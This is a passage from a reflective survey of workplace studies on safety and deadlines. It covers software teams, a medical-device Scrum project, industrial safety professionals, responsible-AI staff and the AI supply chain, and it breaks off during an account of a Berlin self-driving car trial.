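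In Perlow's explanation, crises cause interruptions, which cause more crises. One engineer had just started her main task for the day when a senior manager asked for a demonstration on Monday. She found a colleague to help, and they both spent the morning preparing it. Her own task slipped to the following week, when it became urgent and she had to rush it. Another engineer asked in September for a $5,000 telephone help line for some unfamiliar software. Her managers refused until December, when she was desperately behind and had already worked out most of the answers herself. Engineers told Perlow that they could not get managers' attention for a problem until it had become an emergency. This would be a serious weakness in a team responsible for safety, because a request to prevent an accident nearly always comes before there is an emergency.

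Ditto also rewarded long hours over helping colleagues. In the managers' confidential ranking of software engineers, the comments on all of the top ten mentioned long hours, and the top engineer's entry read "works 80-100 hours/week". Only one member of the group had used the new technology before, and he spent much of his time helping the others. When he told the software manager that he was struggling to finish his own work, the manager replied that he could help people on his own time. This gave him a good reason to keep his knowledge to himself.

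Perlow also describes an engineer whose manager telephoned him at home to ask for a new software release before a meeting at 8:30 the next morning. The engineer thought this would take a miracle but did not say so, although nobody had forbidden him to object. He came in at seven and had the release working at about 11:30. This was a printer project, so his silence probably did little harm beyond embarrassing the manager.

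In the second part of the study, Perlow and the engineers tried to break the cycle by setting aside hours in which nobody would interrupt anybody else. After each phase, the members of the group rated their productivity against what it had been before the experiment:

| Period | Arrangement | Rated their productivity above average |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | Quiet until noon, three days a week | 59% |
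| Second phase | Conversation from 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. every day, quiet otherwise | 41% |
| Third phase | Same as the first | 65% |
| A month after the experiment | Quiet periods that the engineers ran themselves | 47% |

The engineers learned to save up their questions, and managers checked on them less often. The printer came out on time, which only one of the division's products had done before, and the division's vice president credited the experiment.

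He may have been right, but the evidence is thin. The percentages are the engineers' own opinions, and in a group of 17 the difference between 59 and 65 per cent is one person. Perlow had no comparison group. By this stage, the engineers' logs were also so sketchy that she did not use them to measure whether interruptions had fallen.

When Perlow returned six months after the launch, little of the quiet time was left. Managers brought it back when the next product fell behind, but nobody kept to it, because they had no incentive to. Managers were still checking up on people less often two years later, however. Perlow concludes that quiet time could not survive while the cycle remained, and Ditto still had the deadlines and rewards that drove it. Researchers still know little about which changes of this kind last. Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering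 Teams*, reviewed 112 studies of whether team members feel able to admit mistakes and raise concerns without suffering for it. Workload was a recurring obstacle. The studies proposed many remedies but offered limited evidence that any worked or lasted.

### Testing in the time left over

Perlow saw rushed work but did not examine how it affected the software. Martin, Rooksby and colleagues (2007) studied testing in *‘Good’ Organisational Reasons for ‘Bad’ Software Testing*. They spent 30 days between July 2005 and April 2006 at a company they call W1REsys, which had seven employees, four of them programmers. Its product let business customers write one application and run it on many kinds of mobile device.

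According to textbooks, testers should decide in advance what to test, how to test it and what result counts as a pass. The W1REsys programmers came fairly close to this with individual pieces of code, which they tested automatically. When they tested the system as a whole, they used a whiteboard to list things to try, then worked out the tests and what would count as a pass as they went along. They did this in whatever time remained between finishing the code and releasing it.

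They had good reasons. One new feature let customers' applications fetch information from other companies' online services. No customer had specified it, and the company was guessing at what would sell. After a full day of planning, the programmers still did not know whether the idea would work, so they gave one programmer two days to find out. If they had written detailed tests at that point, the tests might have been for a feature that was never built. Once they had built it, one of them tried it with a few free services, first on a pocket computer and then on a mobile phone, and finished late on the Friday when testing was due to end. He thought it might be six months before any customer used the feature, so a fault would have done little harm and the team would have had time to fix it.

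Their tests of a message server are harder to defend. The server sent messages to customers' devices, and the old version had failed often enough that the manager who dealt with customers had taken calls about it at six in the morning. He said they had never found a way to test it except to get a customer with 500 users. The team rebuilt the server some months later, which took three months instead of the three or four weeks he had expected. This time, the programmers tested it by setting up their own computers to imitate thousands of users.

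The first 5,000 messages went through, but at 10,000 the server refused 15 connections. This worried the team until one programmer said "this is just the test harness", meaning that the real system would behave slightly differently. Martin and colleagues do not report that anyone traced the refusals. Then a single failed message stopped the whole queue. The people who had written the code were in the room and soon worked out how to send failed messages to the back. They also found a fault in the order of delivery, which one of them traced by reading the code. After a week, they concluded that the server should handle at least 10,000 connections and that they could tell customers this.

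For this company, that was a tolerable risk. A customer whose messages failed would complain, and the programmers would fix the problem. But normalization of deviance can also begin when people explain away a small anomaly because the test was not quite realistic, and nothing in the team's method would have stopped it. The customer manager also reinterpreted what it meant to pass a test when a release date was close. This is more worrying than the whiteboard, because people who decide what counts as a pass after seeing the result, with a deadline approaching, have little protection against their own optimism.

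Martin and colleagues put "bad" in quotation marks and decline to judge the company's methods. They cite a distinction from Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the laser builders, between trying a technology to discover its limits and showing it to an audience. They apply it to published accounts of testing methods, but it also fits W1REsys. Much of the testing there was meant to produce a demonstration for customers, and a programmer preparing a demonstration looks for a case that works.

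The study explains why the programmers departed from textbook practice much better than it shows that this did no harm. The researchers say bugs in the released product seemed manageable, but they did not count the bugs, and they admit that only later use can show whether a test was adequate. A follow-up, *Testing in the Wild*, uses examples from four projects to argue similarly that teams test enough to satisfy their organisation and its market. *Why Good Developers Write Bad Code*, by Lavallée and Robillard, also reports many decisions made under pressure. They observed the weekly status meetings of a software project at a large telecommunications company for ten months. Meetings are a good place to hear such decisions, but an observer there cannot see what programmers do afterwards at their desks.

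### A medical device built by two methods

If a team postpones tests on a medical device, the first person to discover a fault may be a patient. In *Meshing Agile and Plan-Driven Development in Safety-Critical Software*, Heeager and Nielsen (2020) studied a medical device project at a large pharmaceutical company in Denmark. The project involved more than 100 people, including a software team that grew to 30, and the device had to comply with US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) standards. Over almost two years, the researchers sat in on meetings and read company documents, but most of their material comes from 27 interviews, held in two rounds nearly a year apart. Developers who admit to postponing tests are fairly believable, but they may have taken other shortcuts that they preferred not to mention.

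The company ran the project as a fixed sequence of phases. Before moving to the next phase, each group had to produce documents proving that it had reached its goal. The software team found its tasks and requirements too uncertain for this and adopted Scrum, a method in which a team plans, builds and tests a small piece of software in each short cycle, or "sprint". The team chose two-week sprints, while the other groups continued to work in phases.

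Heeager and Nielsen give enough detail to try separating the team's adjustments that met the standard in substance from those that met it only on paper, though they do not make this distinction themselves. The sprints belong in the first group. The FDA standard recommended the fixed sequence but did not require it, so the team could adopt sprints without breaking the regulator's rules, although doing so departed from the company's habits.

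The same is true of how the team handled its design documents. The company arranged these in a hierarchy, with the hazard analysis near the top and the detailed software design at the bottom. People could change the lower documents fairly easily, and the team wrote these in stages as it learned more. Changes to the higher ones needed slow formal approval. Some of the high-level requirements were vague or contradicted each other, because a marketing group with no special knowledge of software had written them very early. The software team could have quietly built something different, but it spent a long time persuading the rest of the project that the requirements needed rewriting. This was unpopular, but the team eventually succeeded, and the new requirements suited the product better.

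The team wrote much of its other paperwork solely to prove compliance with the standard, and few people read it. Developers shared what they needed to know and dealt with safety problems in short morning meetings, in conversations afterwards and on task boards. A regulator can still learn from documents that the developers never open, but an inspector who read only those documents could have missed much of what the team knew about its own safety problems.

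The gap between procedure and practice was widest in testing. Before a developer could call a task finished, a colleague had to review it, and the unit tests, which check one small piece of code by itself, had to cover every condition and decision in the code. Developers often started on new functions before the review and unit tests were done. Some of this software went into the full system without proper unit tests, and several errors turned up in the system test. Every sprint was supposed to end with tested software, but Heeager and Nielsen found that the team never managed this. Postponing the work saved little time, because the regulations required a more formal procedure for errors found in the system test.

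Deadlines were part of the reason. Managers kept asking for new functions in the prototype so they could show it to their superiors and the marketing staff. Developers who were short of time before a release tended to argue that the unfinished code mattered more than the tests. The team also suddenly had to produce a batch of safety documents to pass a milestone. But several developers lacked the skills to write proper unit tests, and more time alone would not have fixed that.

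The team also filled the important role of "product owner" in name only. Scrum requires a product owner to speak for the customer and make daily decisions about the product. Management would not pay for one, so the job went to the software architect, who had neither the knowledge nor the authority for it. He wrote the descriptions of how people would use the device and then designed the software from them. As he told the researchers, any misunderstanding in the descriptions would end up in the software, because he did both. This broke no safety rule, since the FDA did not require a product owner, but it removed a second person's check on a decision that affected patients.

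### What carries over from ordinary software

Perlow's cycle of interruptions seems to exist in safety-critical work. The architect on the medical device said that every sprint in his half year at the company had been interrupted from outside. Other groups wanted software to help test their hardware, or had changed their requirements. Some interruptions came from serious errors that the system test had found in earlier software. Developers had probably caused part of this extra work by postponing so many unit tests, and it left them with less time for the next round of tests. Heeager and Nielsen do not describe this as a cycle and did not measure it, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

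Perlow's remedy applies less well here because some of the interruptions concerned serious safety problems in the device, and a developer should not have to wait until noon to hear about them. The medical team had an arrangement that was better, at least in theory. Other groups were supposed to take their requests to the Scrum Master, who looked after the team's working method and would decide whether a request justified interrupting the sprint. In practice, the hardware and mechanics groups repeatedly went straight to the developers.

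This workaround was probably harmful, although each visit must have looked like ordinary cooperation. The official route already let urgent requests through. Avoiding it saved the other groups a little time, but their requests then bypassed the one person whose job was to weigh them against the team's unfinished work.

The whiteboard lists at W1REsys, by contrast, were not workarounds, because no company rule required anything else. They were mostly sensible, because W1REsys could leave some faults for its customers to find. The customers would lose time but not their health, and the programmers could repair the product quickly. These reasons do not apply to a medical device. The device team could not leave faults for patients to find, and every correction after the system test had to go through a formal procedure.

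The observation that people test what their organisation needs from them does carry over to safety-critical work. W1REsys needed something to show customers, and the pharmaceutical company's managers needed a prototype to show their superiors. The software team's process manager did not convince those managers until very late in the project that testing was just as essential. There is less evidence that Ditto's rewards for long hours have an equivalent in safety-critical teams, because Heeager and Nielsen do not report how the pharmaceutical company judged its developers.

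These cases suggest that the danger of a shortcut depends mainly on who would discover a mistake, and when. Programmers who leave a feature untested have time to find the fault themselves if no customer will use it for six months. When a unit test on a medical device is skipped, a fault that a later test also misses can reach the patient. Whether a shortcut breaks a written rule is a much poorer guide to its danger, since the architect's double role broke none. However, none of these researchers counted faults or injuries after release, so this judgement is based on how each shortcut could go wrong, not on how often it did.

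### Code that nobody on the team wrote

Engineers who use a tool that writes code for them have to decide how far to trust what it produces. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2021) examined this decision in a case study at NASA, *Trust in Collaborative Automation in High Stakes Software Engineering Work*. *Life and AI at NASA* (Ostrowska, 2026) is a doctoral ethnography of how scientists and engineers at the agency make tools for exploring other worlds.

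Written procedures may be of limited help with such a decision. *Trusting Computers Through Trusting Humans* describes software for aeroplane flight systems at a military aircraft company, where one of the researchers took part in quality assurance. The company's procedures could not accommodate automatically generated code. The chapter argues that quality standards, including military ones, have trust between people built into them. A plausible example is a reviewer who knows that a colleague is careful with timing but careless with units, and reads that colleague's code accordingly. This knowledge is not written down, and the reviewer has no similar experience with a new tool.

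*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, found that some articles treat trust as the rate at which developers accept the code an AI coding assistant offers. The reviewers consider this too simplistic because it ignores how people come to trust something.

The rate at which developers accept code is a particularly bad measure for teams under deadline. A developer may accept code because she has checked it carefully or because it is late on Friday and the release is due, and the rate is the same either way. A researcher sitting beside her could usually tell which reason applied.

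## Safety specialists in industrial and technology companies

Many companies employ people solely to make other people's work safer. Industrial companies call them safety professionals, and technology companies may call them responsible-AI or AI ethics staff. They inspect, advise, review and write reports, but somebody else runs the operation and sets its deadlines. NASA's safety staff depended on the booster engineers to tell them which problems were serious. Studies of similar jobs elsewhere suggest that these specialists often have trouble changing the work they are supposed to make safer.

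### What safety professionals do all day

For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months about their recent activities, and an embedded researcher spent more than 240 hours observing in the field. The study's abstract does not name the employer or the industry. The monthly interviews were a sensible choice because people describing last month's tasks have less room for general statements about the job's importance.

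The official purpose of the job is to prevent harm to people, but the safety professionals often could not tell the researchers what each task was meant to achieve. They concentrated on administration, on demonstrating safety to others, and on affirming that everyone valued safety. The researchers found no work aimed at reducing the risks to workers. The objectives of line managers, who run the operation, took priority over the safety professionals' advice.

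Finding an absence is a strong claim, and the method of analysis may have contributed to it. The researchers sorted the tasks into four categories that two of them had already proposed in a theory of what safety staff do, so the study cannot show that these are the right categories. But one category covers physical changes to the workplace, and the researchers could have found plenty of such work if the safety professionals had been doing it.

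Questionnaires give a more flattering picture of safety specialists' work. *Safety II professionals* (Provan, Woods and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey of 5,495 people in 12 countries. In every country, most respondents said they assessed workplace risks, made physical inspections and investigated accidents. These tasks can lead someone to remove a hazard, but a list of tasks does not show how much of the week each takes or whether the workplace changes afterwards.

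The same paper reports no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve safety in their organisations. Such evidence would be hard to find even if they were very effective. Dangerous workplaces probably hire more of them, so comparing accident rates between companies with many and few safety professionals could easily make the professionals look harmful.

Safety specialists' lack of authority is partly deliberate. Line managers are accountable for accidents, so they have the final say on safety in their own areas. There is a good argument for this, since managers who could hand safety over to a specialist might stop thinking about it. But specialists then depend on good relations with the people whose work they check. In an episode of their podcast, *What do safety professionals believe about themselves?*, Rae and Provan discuss an earlier study in which safety professionals valued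 belonging and involvement but also needed authority for parts of the job. It is difficult to have both, because a specialist who stops a job may soon need the same manager's cooperation.

### Safety work and the safety of work

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish *safety work*, which is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as audits, risk assessments and reports, from the *safety of work*, which is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance, though it may also prevent injuries. Organisations find it extremely difficult to measure the injuries they have prevented, so they offer evidence of their safety work instead.

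*Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk by Provan and Rae (2020) to Australian workplace inspectors, explains the difference through examples. Rae names things that directly affect whether people get hurt, such as their surroundings, their tools, how they do the task and whether anyone is nearby to help. Most safety work affects these only through a chain of steps. A safety induction, for example, has to change what a new worker knows, and that has to change what they do on site, perhaps weeks later. People can reasonably disagree about how often every step works.

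The theory divides safety work into four types:

| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social | To affirm that people value safety | A "safety moment", when someone opens a meeting with a few words about safety |
| Demonstrated | To prove to outsiders that the work is safe | Writing down a "Take 5", a quick check for hazards before a task, so that someone can see it later |
| Administrative | To set and follow safety rules | Keeping the documents in the safety management system up to date |
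| Physical | To change the workplace itself | Replacing an improvised tool with the right one |

One activity can serve more than one purpose. Workers may avoid an injury by pausing to look for hazards, but the written record of the pause is for a client or an inspector. A hostile blog post, *smoke screen safety*, objects that safety is about helping people tackle risk and is none of these four things. The objection has some force, because when an experienced supervisor helps a nervous worker think through a job, the conversation may well prevent an injury but does not fit comfortably into any row of the table.

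Some safety work is merely wasteful. Provan found a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware chain. Safety work can also do harm. Field staff at another company told him they would report only what they could not hide, such as broken equipment that the engineers would notice anyway. They expected to be judged for not following the rules if they reported anything else. This presumably made the company's incident figures look better.

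Provan also describes how schedules can come to depend on a shortcut. In one confined-space job, people worked two and a half times faster without fall-protection equipment. If managers base the schedule on how long the job normally takes, it leaves no time for using the equipment. If a safety professional then insists on the equipment without getting the workers more time, they cannot comply and still finish on schedule. These stories come from a talk, not a systematic study, but the mechanism is plausible and would work the same way for a software team that routinely skipped its tests.

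### What the documents are good for

Havinga and Rae (2024) point out in *Pluralist Function Interrogation* that ethnographers of safety tend either to describe practice sympathetically or to criticise it from outside, and they recommend doing both. Safety paperwork is easy to criticise, as the 26 pages on weeds show, but the sympathetic reading deserves as much attention.

Rae and Provan themselves point out that an organisation that did no safety work could not convince regulators and clients that it was doing enough, and so could not keep operating. Outsiders often have little else to go on. Rae mentions road crews who maintain water systems and are so hard to find that even their own company's staff have to phone the supervisor to locate them. The crew therefore knows when an inspection is coming, so the inspector never sees how they work on an ordinary day.

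A better defence of paperwork is that it helps people who do not work side by side to coordinate, and lets others hold them to account. At NASA, structural secrecy arose partly because senior managers had too little paperwork, and people could reconstruct the booster decisions afterwards only because the engineers had written down their reasoning.

The safety case is probably the most ambitious document of this kind. It is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is usually a tree with one large claim at the top, which the writers divide into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence such as a test report. For a pump that delivers drugs into a patient's vein, the top claim might be that the pump is safe to use on a hospital ward, and one of the smaller claims might be that it cannot exceed the prescribed dose. The US Food and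 Drug Administration asks manufacturers of these pumps to submit safety cases, and the UK Ministry of Defence requires them from its contractors.

In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine people with experience of safety cases, including software developers, safety analysts, university researchers and two assessors from a US certifying agency. Seven valued the safety case as a means of communication. One assessor said that it helped manufacturers explain a design to somebody who knew nothing about it, and helped both sides be specific when there was a problem. A safety analyst said that writing the argument down exposed assumptions, and that the analyst then had to ask whether there was any evidence for them.

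If the missing evidence leads to another test, and the test finds a fault, the paperwork has made the pump safer. Paperwork can therefore contribute directly to the safety of work, but only if someone can still change the design because of it. People who start after the design is fixed can do little except defend the design. Seven interviewees advised starting the safety case early and updating it as the system developed, and one of the researchers said that constructing it should drive design decisions.

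The interviewees also had complaints. Large safety cases were hard to navigate and went out of date when the software changed. Few people had the skill to write a good one, and companies in sensitive industries rarely shared examples. The manufacturer writes the argument for its own product, so it may overlook a danger or leave one out. This last problem seems the hardest to fix, because better software for drawing trees would not help. The study probably understates the complaints, since the people who accepted, out of 45 invited, may have liked safety cases more than the rest.

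A larger survey, Gleirscher and Nyokabi's *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018), suggests that much of the judgement behind such documents comes from outside them. The 124 respondents, who worked on safety-critical systems and software, based their safety decisions mainly on expert opinion and project memory. In earlier work, the researchers had read four years of questions and answers on practitioners' online channels, where people worried that others misunderstood their role. They also discussed how to apply standards and whether their hazard analyses were complete, which somebody with experience has to judge even when a standard requires the analysis.

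Gleirscher and Nyokabi also found no evidence that safety was typically a question of costs and benefits. This seems to conflict with their finding that line managers' objectives took priority over safety advice. Both can be true if specialists assess how dangerous a hazard is and managers then decide what to do about it. The survey mostly covers the specialists' assessments.

They also cite interviews with 14 practitioners who had to analyse how changes to a system might affect its safety. Like the safety professionals who could not name an objective for their tasks, these practitioners had difficulty understanding why they were doing the analysis. They also struggled to trust earlier analyses.

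### Responsible-AI staff and the launch date

From about 2018, large technology companies published principles for the ethical use of AI and hired people to put them into practice. These employees worried mostly about discrimination, privacy and other social harms, and less often about physical injury. They had fewer laws and standards to rely on than industrial safety professionals, and their profession was only a few years old.

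Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics. They contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four interviewees did not allow recording. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars, but did not observe anyone at work inside a company. Their account therefore relies heavily on the ethics workers' side of a disagreement, although four interviewees worked in machine learning without an ethics role.

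The ethics workers mostly found their colleagues agreeable. One, whom the researchers call Sam, said nobody was antagonistic, but there was pressure "to get this thing out". Product managers controlled time and money. If an evaluation needed new data, the ethics worker might have to persuade the product team to pay for it. Another interviewee said sometimes no vice-president was willing to support a team that was in the way of somebody's launch.

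Timing mattered here, as it did for safety cases. Ethics workers had good experiences when a team consulted them at the idea stage, because their suggestions could shape the product. But teams often came to them after training a model and shortly before releasing it. Any serious suggestion then meant a delay, and the ethics worker looked like the cause.

Companies also wanted numbers. When ethics workers recommended software to measure a model's performance for different groups of people, engineers asked what score they had to reach, perhaps 80 or 85 per cent, but there was often no legal or scientific answer. An intern called James had to find evidence that his company's platform was causing harm in real life. The evidence had to show that the company would lose more money by ignoring the harm than by making people use the platform less. He never saw evidence that strong. Thiokol's engineers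 had faced a similar burden of proof the night before the Challenger launch.

The ethics workers had little formal authority, so they relied on persuasion. One, called Dave, would find out which team member had the most influence before presenting his results. Another, called Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Her approach is sensible, but it works only for problems that also make the product worse. It would be much harder to make her case about a profitable product that harms people who do not use it.

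People do not write this knowledge down, and companies kept losing it when they reorganised their teams. James had three bosses in three months. He could not find out what earlier staff had tried, so he risked repeating it. Reorganisations also broke up relationships that ethics workers had built slowly and relied on for almost all their work.

The researchers also spoke to Siva, a director who did not work on ethics. He had never consulted his company's fairness team and said he had no need to, because launches went through review and the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly and publicly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Separately, the researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about responsible-AI teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. The sample is far too small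 to generalise from, but it suggests that some of these teams were easy to ignore because people did not know they existed.

Raising a concern could be personally risky. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem close to a launch, with no protection if he spoke up. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines in 2020.

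A few interviewees worked at companies with a more formal process. Product teams there had to complete an impact assessment at the start, and a committee reviewed any use identified in it as sensitive. These interviewees usually liked the process. Many others cited privacy and security as examples to follow because checks were already routine there. They were less sure about checklists, which would not correct anything by themselves but might at least bring in an expert.

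Industrial safety professionals already had much of what these ethics workers wanted, including legal requirements and a recognised role, yet the 2019 ethnography found them doing mainly administrative and demonstrative work. Formal procedures probably make specialists harder to ignore, but they don't give specialists control over the launch date, and they create many more documents to maintain.

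### Somebody else's module

Engineers' own accounts support the ethics workers' complaint that others saw their concerns as "somebody else's problem". Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who built AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees generally accepted that AI could do harm, but they tended to believe that dealing with that harm was someone else's job.

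Widder and Nafus trace this partly to *modularity*, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts. A programmer can use a part without knowing how it works inside, and the person who wrote it does not need to know what others will build with it. This has been standard practice since the 1970s, and large systems would be very hard to build without it. A surveillance camera that detects people at the edge of a power plant may contain a method from a university, a model from an open-source library and adjustments by the company that installed it. Widder and Nafus describe this as a supply chain, and they found people at every point in the chain who assigned responsibility to someone elsewhere in it.

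One academic researcher who had developed a general way to improve machine-learning models did not think it could be abused more than any other machine-learning method. Another interviewee compared such work to making the machines that make pipes, and did not see how he could have stopped a buyer from using the pipes for gun barrels.

Further along, an engineer built demonstrations of machine translation from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it was open source. He knew that translations could be biased, but he expected the next engineer to know this too, and thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Closer to the users, a technical lead built virtual-reality software for defence customers. Programme managers dealt with the customers, which allowed him to "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".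 He thought it was right not to be involved.

Each of these positions is reasonable to some extent. The academic could not have known about every future use of his method, and an engineer who tried to investigate all of them would never finish anything. But if the researcher relies on the engineer to check for problems, and the engineer relies on the client, the client may end up with a system whose weaknesses nobody has examined for that particular use. At NASA, information was lost on its way up a single hierarchy, whereas here people often had not agreed who should receive it.

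The engineers also had more control than some of them admitted. One team supplied tools that detect faces in pictures, but removed the parts that would have made it easy to identify whose face it was. Others could still build an identification system, but it would take more effort. Another team had a potential client who wanted to use cameras to track garment workers. An engineer on the team looked through the videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the system would record their breaks as doing nothing. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went away.

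The delay protected the garment workers, but only because one person happened to look closely at the data. It also left no record that anyone had objected, so another team at the same company could have accepted a similar request from the next client. A formal refusal would have been more useful to others, although it might have been riskier for her.

The companies had ethics forms, but the engineers had trouble with them. One engineer, filling in a privacy questionnaire about a speech dataset, was asked how the storage was secured, which only the IT department knew. An engineer on a body-scanning product felt that some of the questions concerned the wider business and that he had no authority to answer them. Teams sometimes gave the work to contractors. One contractor wrote a team's first model card, a short document meant to show later users what a model is for and where it may fail. A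 contractor can do this well, but a temporary team member is unlikely to know about weaknesses that the others have stopped mentioning.

Widder and Nafus suggest several remedies. Companies could keep the modules but pass a model card along the chain, with each engineer adding what they know. Customers could ask their suppliers harder questions and write the answers into contracts. The most radical option is to give up modularity and build each system together with the people it will affect. One team in North Carolina did something close to this with community health workers. Producing a patient intake form took them 19 months of weekly meetings and six more months of less frequent ones. Few companies would accept that pace. Harder questions from customers seem more realistic, because they give suppliers a commercial reason to know the answers.

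### What the studies of 2025 and 2026 add

The situation Ali's and Widder's interviewees described has partly changed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. In the older studies, responsible-AI work usually depended on individual enthusiasts, and people might discover a bias by accident or start a fairness check after a chat at the water cooler. Studies since 2023 describe specialist jobs, internal policies and regular testing procedures. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which is a reason for some caution about the positive findings, though they also report many negative ones.

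More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible-AI work less priority than other AI development. Staff often have to fit their evaluations into the product team's timetable, and some say this leaves time for only superficial bias checks. Start-ups find the work harder still, because they are struggling to survive and seldom have a dedicated team. The count does not measure how many companies behave this way, since researchers tend to interview similar people in similar places. But the complaint still appears in the most recent studies, after companies introduced formal responsible-AI roles, which suggests that the lack of such roles was not the main problem.

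The review also contains signs that responsible AI is acquiring the paperwork problems of industrial safety. Some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. This gives people a reason to write documents that nobody used to write, even if nobody reads them. Practitioners in several studies feared that their procedures were becoming "check-the-box" exercises. In one study, people ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair, which is demonstrated safety in Rae and Provan's terms.

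Interviews in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) suggest that it is still exhausting to argue for fairness in organisations that care about performance and speed. One participant called it "talking about values in a space that only measures output". James had faced much the same difficulty several years earlier.

Product managers, who had the power in Ali's account, now have a problem similar to the engineers'. Those in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) were using or building products with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They often knew little about the underlying models, which made their decisions hard to justify. They also tended to assume that someone else was handling responsible use, especially if their leaders did not say that everyone shared the responsibility. They had few incentives to sacrifice speed for responsible use.

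Generative AI has made the supply chain matter more. A company that trains a large model may have no access to data about its eventual users, and a company that builds a product on the model may not know how the supplier designed it. To check for bias, the supplier may need sensitive data that its customer holds. In Widder and Nafus's interviews, engineers often chose not to look beyond their own module, but some would now need a contract that gave them access before they could.

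Other recent papers also describe blame being spread in this way. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that this can happen inside one organisation, when several teams or levels of management share responsibility and nobody has to answer for the outcome. The idea is now widely accepted, but less new evidence supports it than the number of papers suggests. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), for example, cites Widder and Nafus's interviews as evidence for it, and Deng and colleagues say that the studies they reviewed gave supply chains relatively little attention.

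Direct observation is also still rare. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while watching them work. Deng and colleagues call for longer fieldwork and research inside frontier laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where they expect the pace and the stakes to create different problems.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) shows what even modest observation can add. The researchers worked with a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI procedures. They sat in on governance and project meetings, talked to developers and interviewed five members of staff. They had planned to improve the templates, checklists and audits, but soon found a bigger problem in the people who were supposed to fill them in, many of whom resisted the process or saw no connection between it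 and their own work.

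## A university self-driving car project in Berlin

Between June 2012 and November 2015, Göde Both repeatedly visited a group of computer scientists at the Freie Universität Berlin who tested a self-driving car on public roads. His book *Keeping Autonomous Driving Alive* (2020) describes what he saw, much of it from the back seat. The book is mainly about masculinity and the stories roboticists tell about the future, but its chapter on street trials describes in detail how people supervised a machine that could hurt someone.

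Both, who had a degree in computer science, was moving into social science when a friend told him about the project, called AutoNOMOS. He approached its head, Raúl Rojas, at the friend's thesis defence, and Rojas let him in, seeing the study as a form of "project documentation". Most of Both's visits were outside teaching terms. He took notes, filmed five test drives and recorded nine interviews, eight of them with current or former members. His training helped him follow the technical talk, though he worried that it also stopped him noticing what computer scientists take for granted. The team was used to journalists, and some members gave him the same sales talk they gave them.

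He also arrived late in the project, after a €2.2 million grant that had paid for 12 researchers and eight student assistants had run out. The core team shrank from eight people to five while he was there, and they spent most of their time maintaining the car and showing it to visitors. The study is therefore more about keeping an existing self-driving car running than about designing one. All the team members' names in the study are invented, except Rojas's.

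### Permission to drive

The car was a Volkswagen Passat with laser scanners, radar, cameras, a very precise satellite positioning unit and a laptop that could control the steering, accelerator and brakes. The authorities set two conditions for a permit.

First, a licensed workshop had to approve the modifications. Automotive engineers at another Berlin university refused, as did the Freie Universität's own workshop, because they did not want to be liable for changes they had not made. The man who sold the team its tyres eventually signed the approval. According to Stefan, a team member, he signed gladly because he was very fond of the project. *Both* does not specify how closely he inspected the car.

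The second condition was more substantial: the team had to write a safety concept, a protocol for test drives. It required two trained people in the car, and tests in simulation and on closed ground before the car went on public roads. On a former airfield, inspectors made the car turn its steering wheel sharply at speed, and Thomas, the project's first safety driver, had to bring it back under control. He succeeded, but he knew that a fault was coming, whereas on an ordinary street he would have had to notice it first.

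### From the office to the street

Preparation for a street trial began at a desk. The car could drive itself only on a route it had already travelled and the team had mapped to within a few centimetres. Michael, who was usually the safety driver when Both was there, opened a recording of an earlier drive and laid the car's track over the map. In places, the track left the road. He added the laser data and began to correct the map. When Both asked how he could tell the road from everything else on the screen, he said he could see the cycle lane, for example, just by looking. A second recording fitted the map well, and Michael suspected someone had logged the first without correcting the satellite positions.

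He and a colleague, Timo, then walked to the physics laboratory where the car was parked. They pushed it outside before starting the engine, to keep exhaust out of the room. They opened the boot, switched on the systems in a fixed order and connected the laptop.

Michael drove by hand to the test route, a street in front of the university's main building with a strip of grass and trees down the middle. One sensor was not working, so he got out and restarted it. Back at the wheel, he counted down from three, flicked a switch and rested his hands in his lap. He soon had to take hold of the wheel again because the car was not keeping to its lane. An error in the satellite positioning meant that the laptop showed the car on the wrong side of the grass. He stopped, and he and Timo fixed the problem and carried on.

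An earlier article by Both, *Accomplishing Autonomous Driving*, presents this as a single outing, but the book dates the preparation to February 2013 and the drive to March 2014. The steps are probably still typical.

The second person in the car was officially the "system observer", though everyone called him the co-pilot. He sat in the passenger seat with the laptop on his knees and warned the safety driver of turns and lane changes that the software was planning. Before each handover, the safety driver looked for vehicles close behind and checked with the co-pilot what the car would do next. If the software was planning a speed of zero, the car would stop abruptly as soon as the safety driver flicked the switch, and a vehicle behind might hit it.

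### A polite driver and an unexplained obstacle

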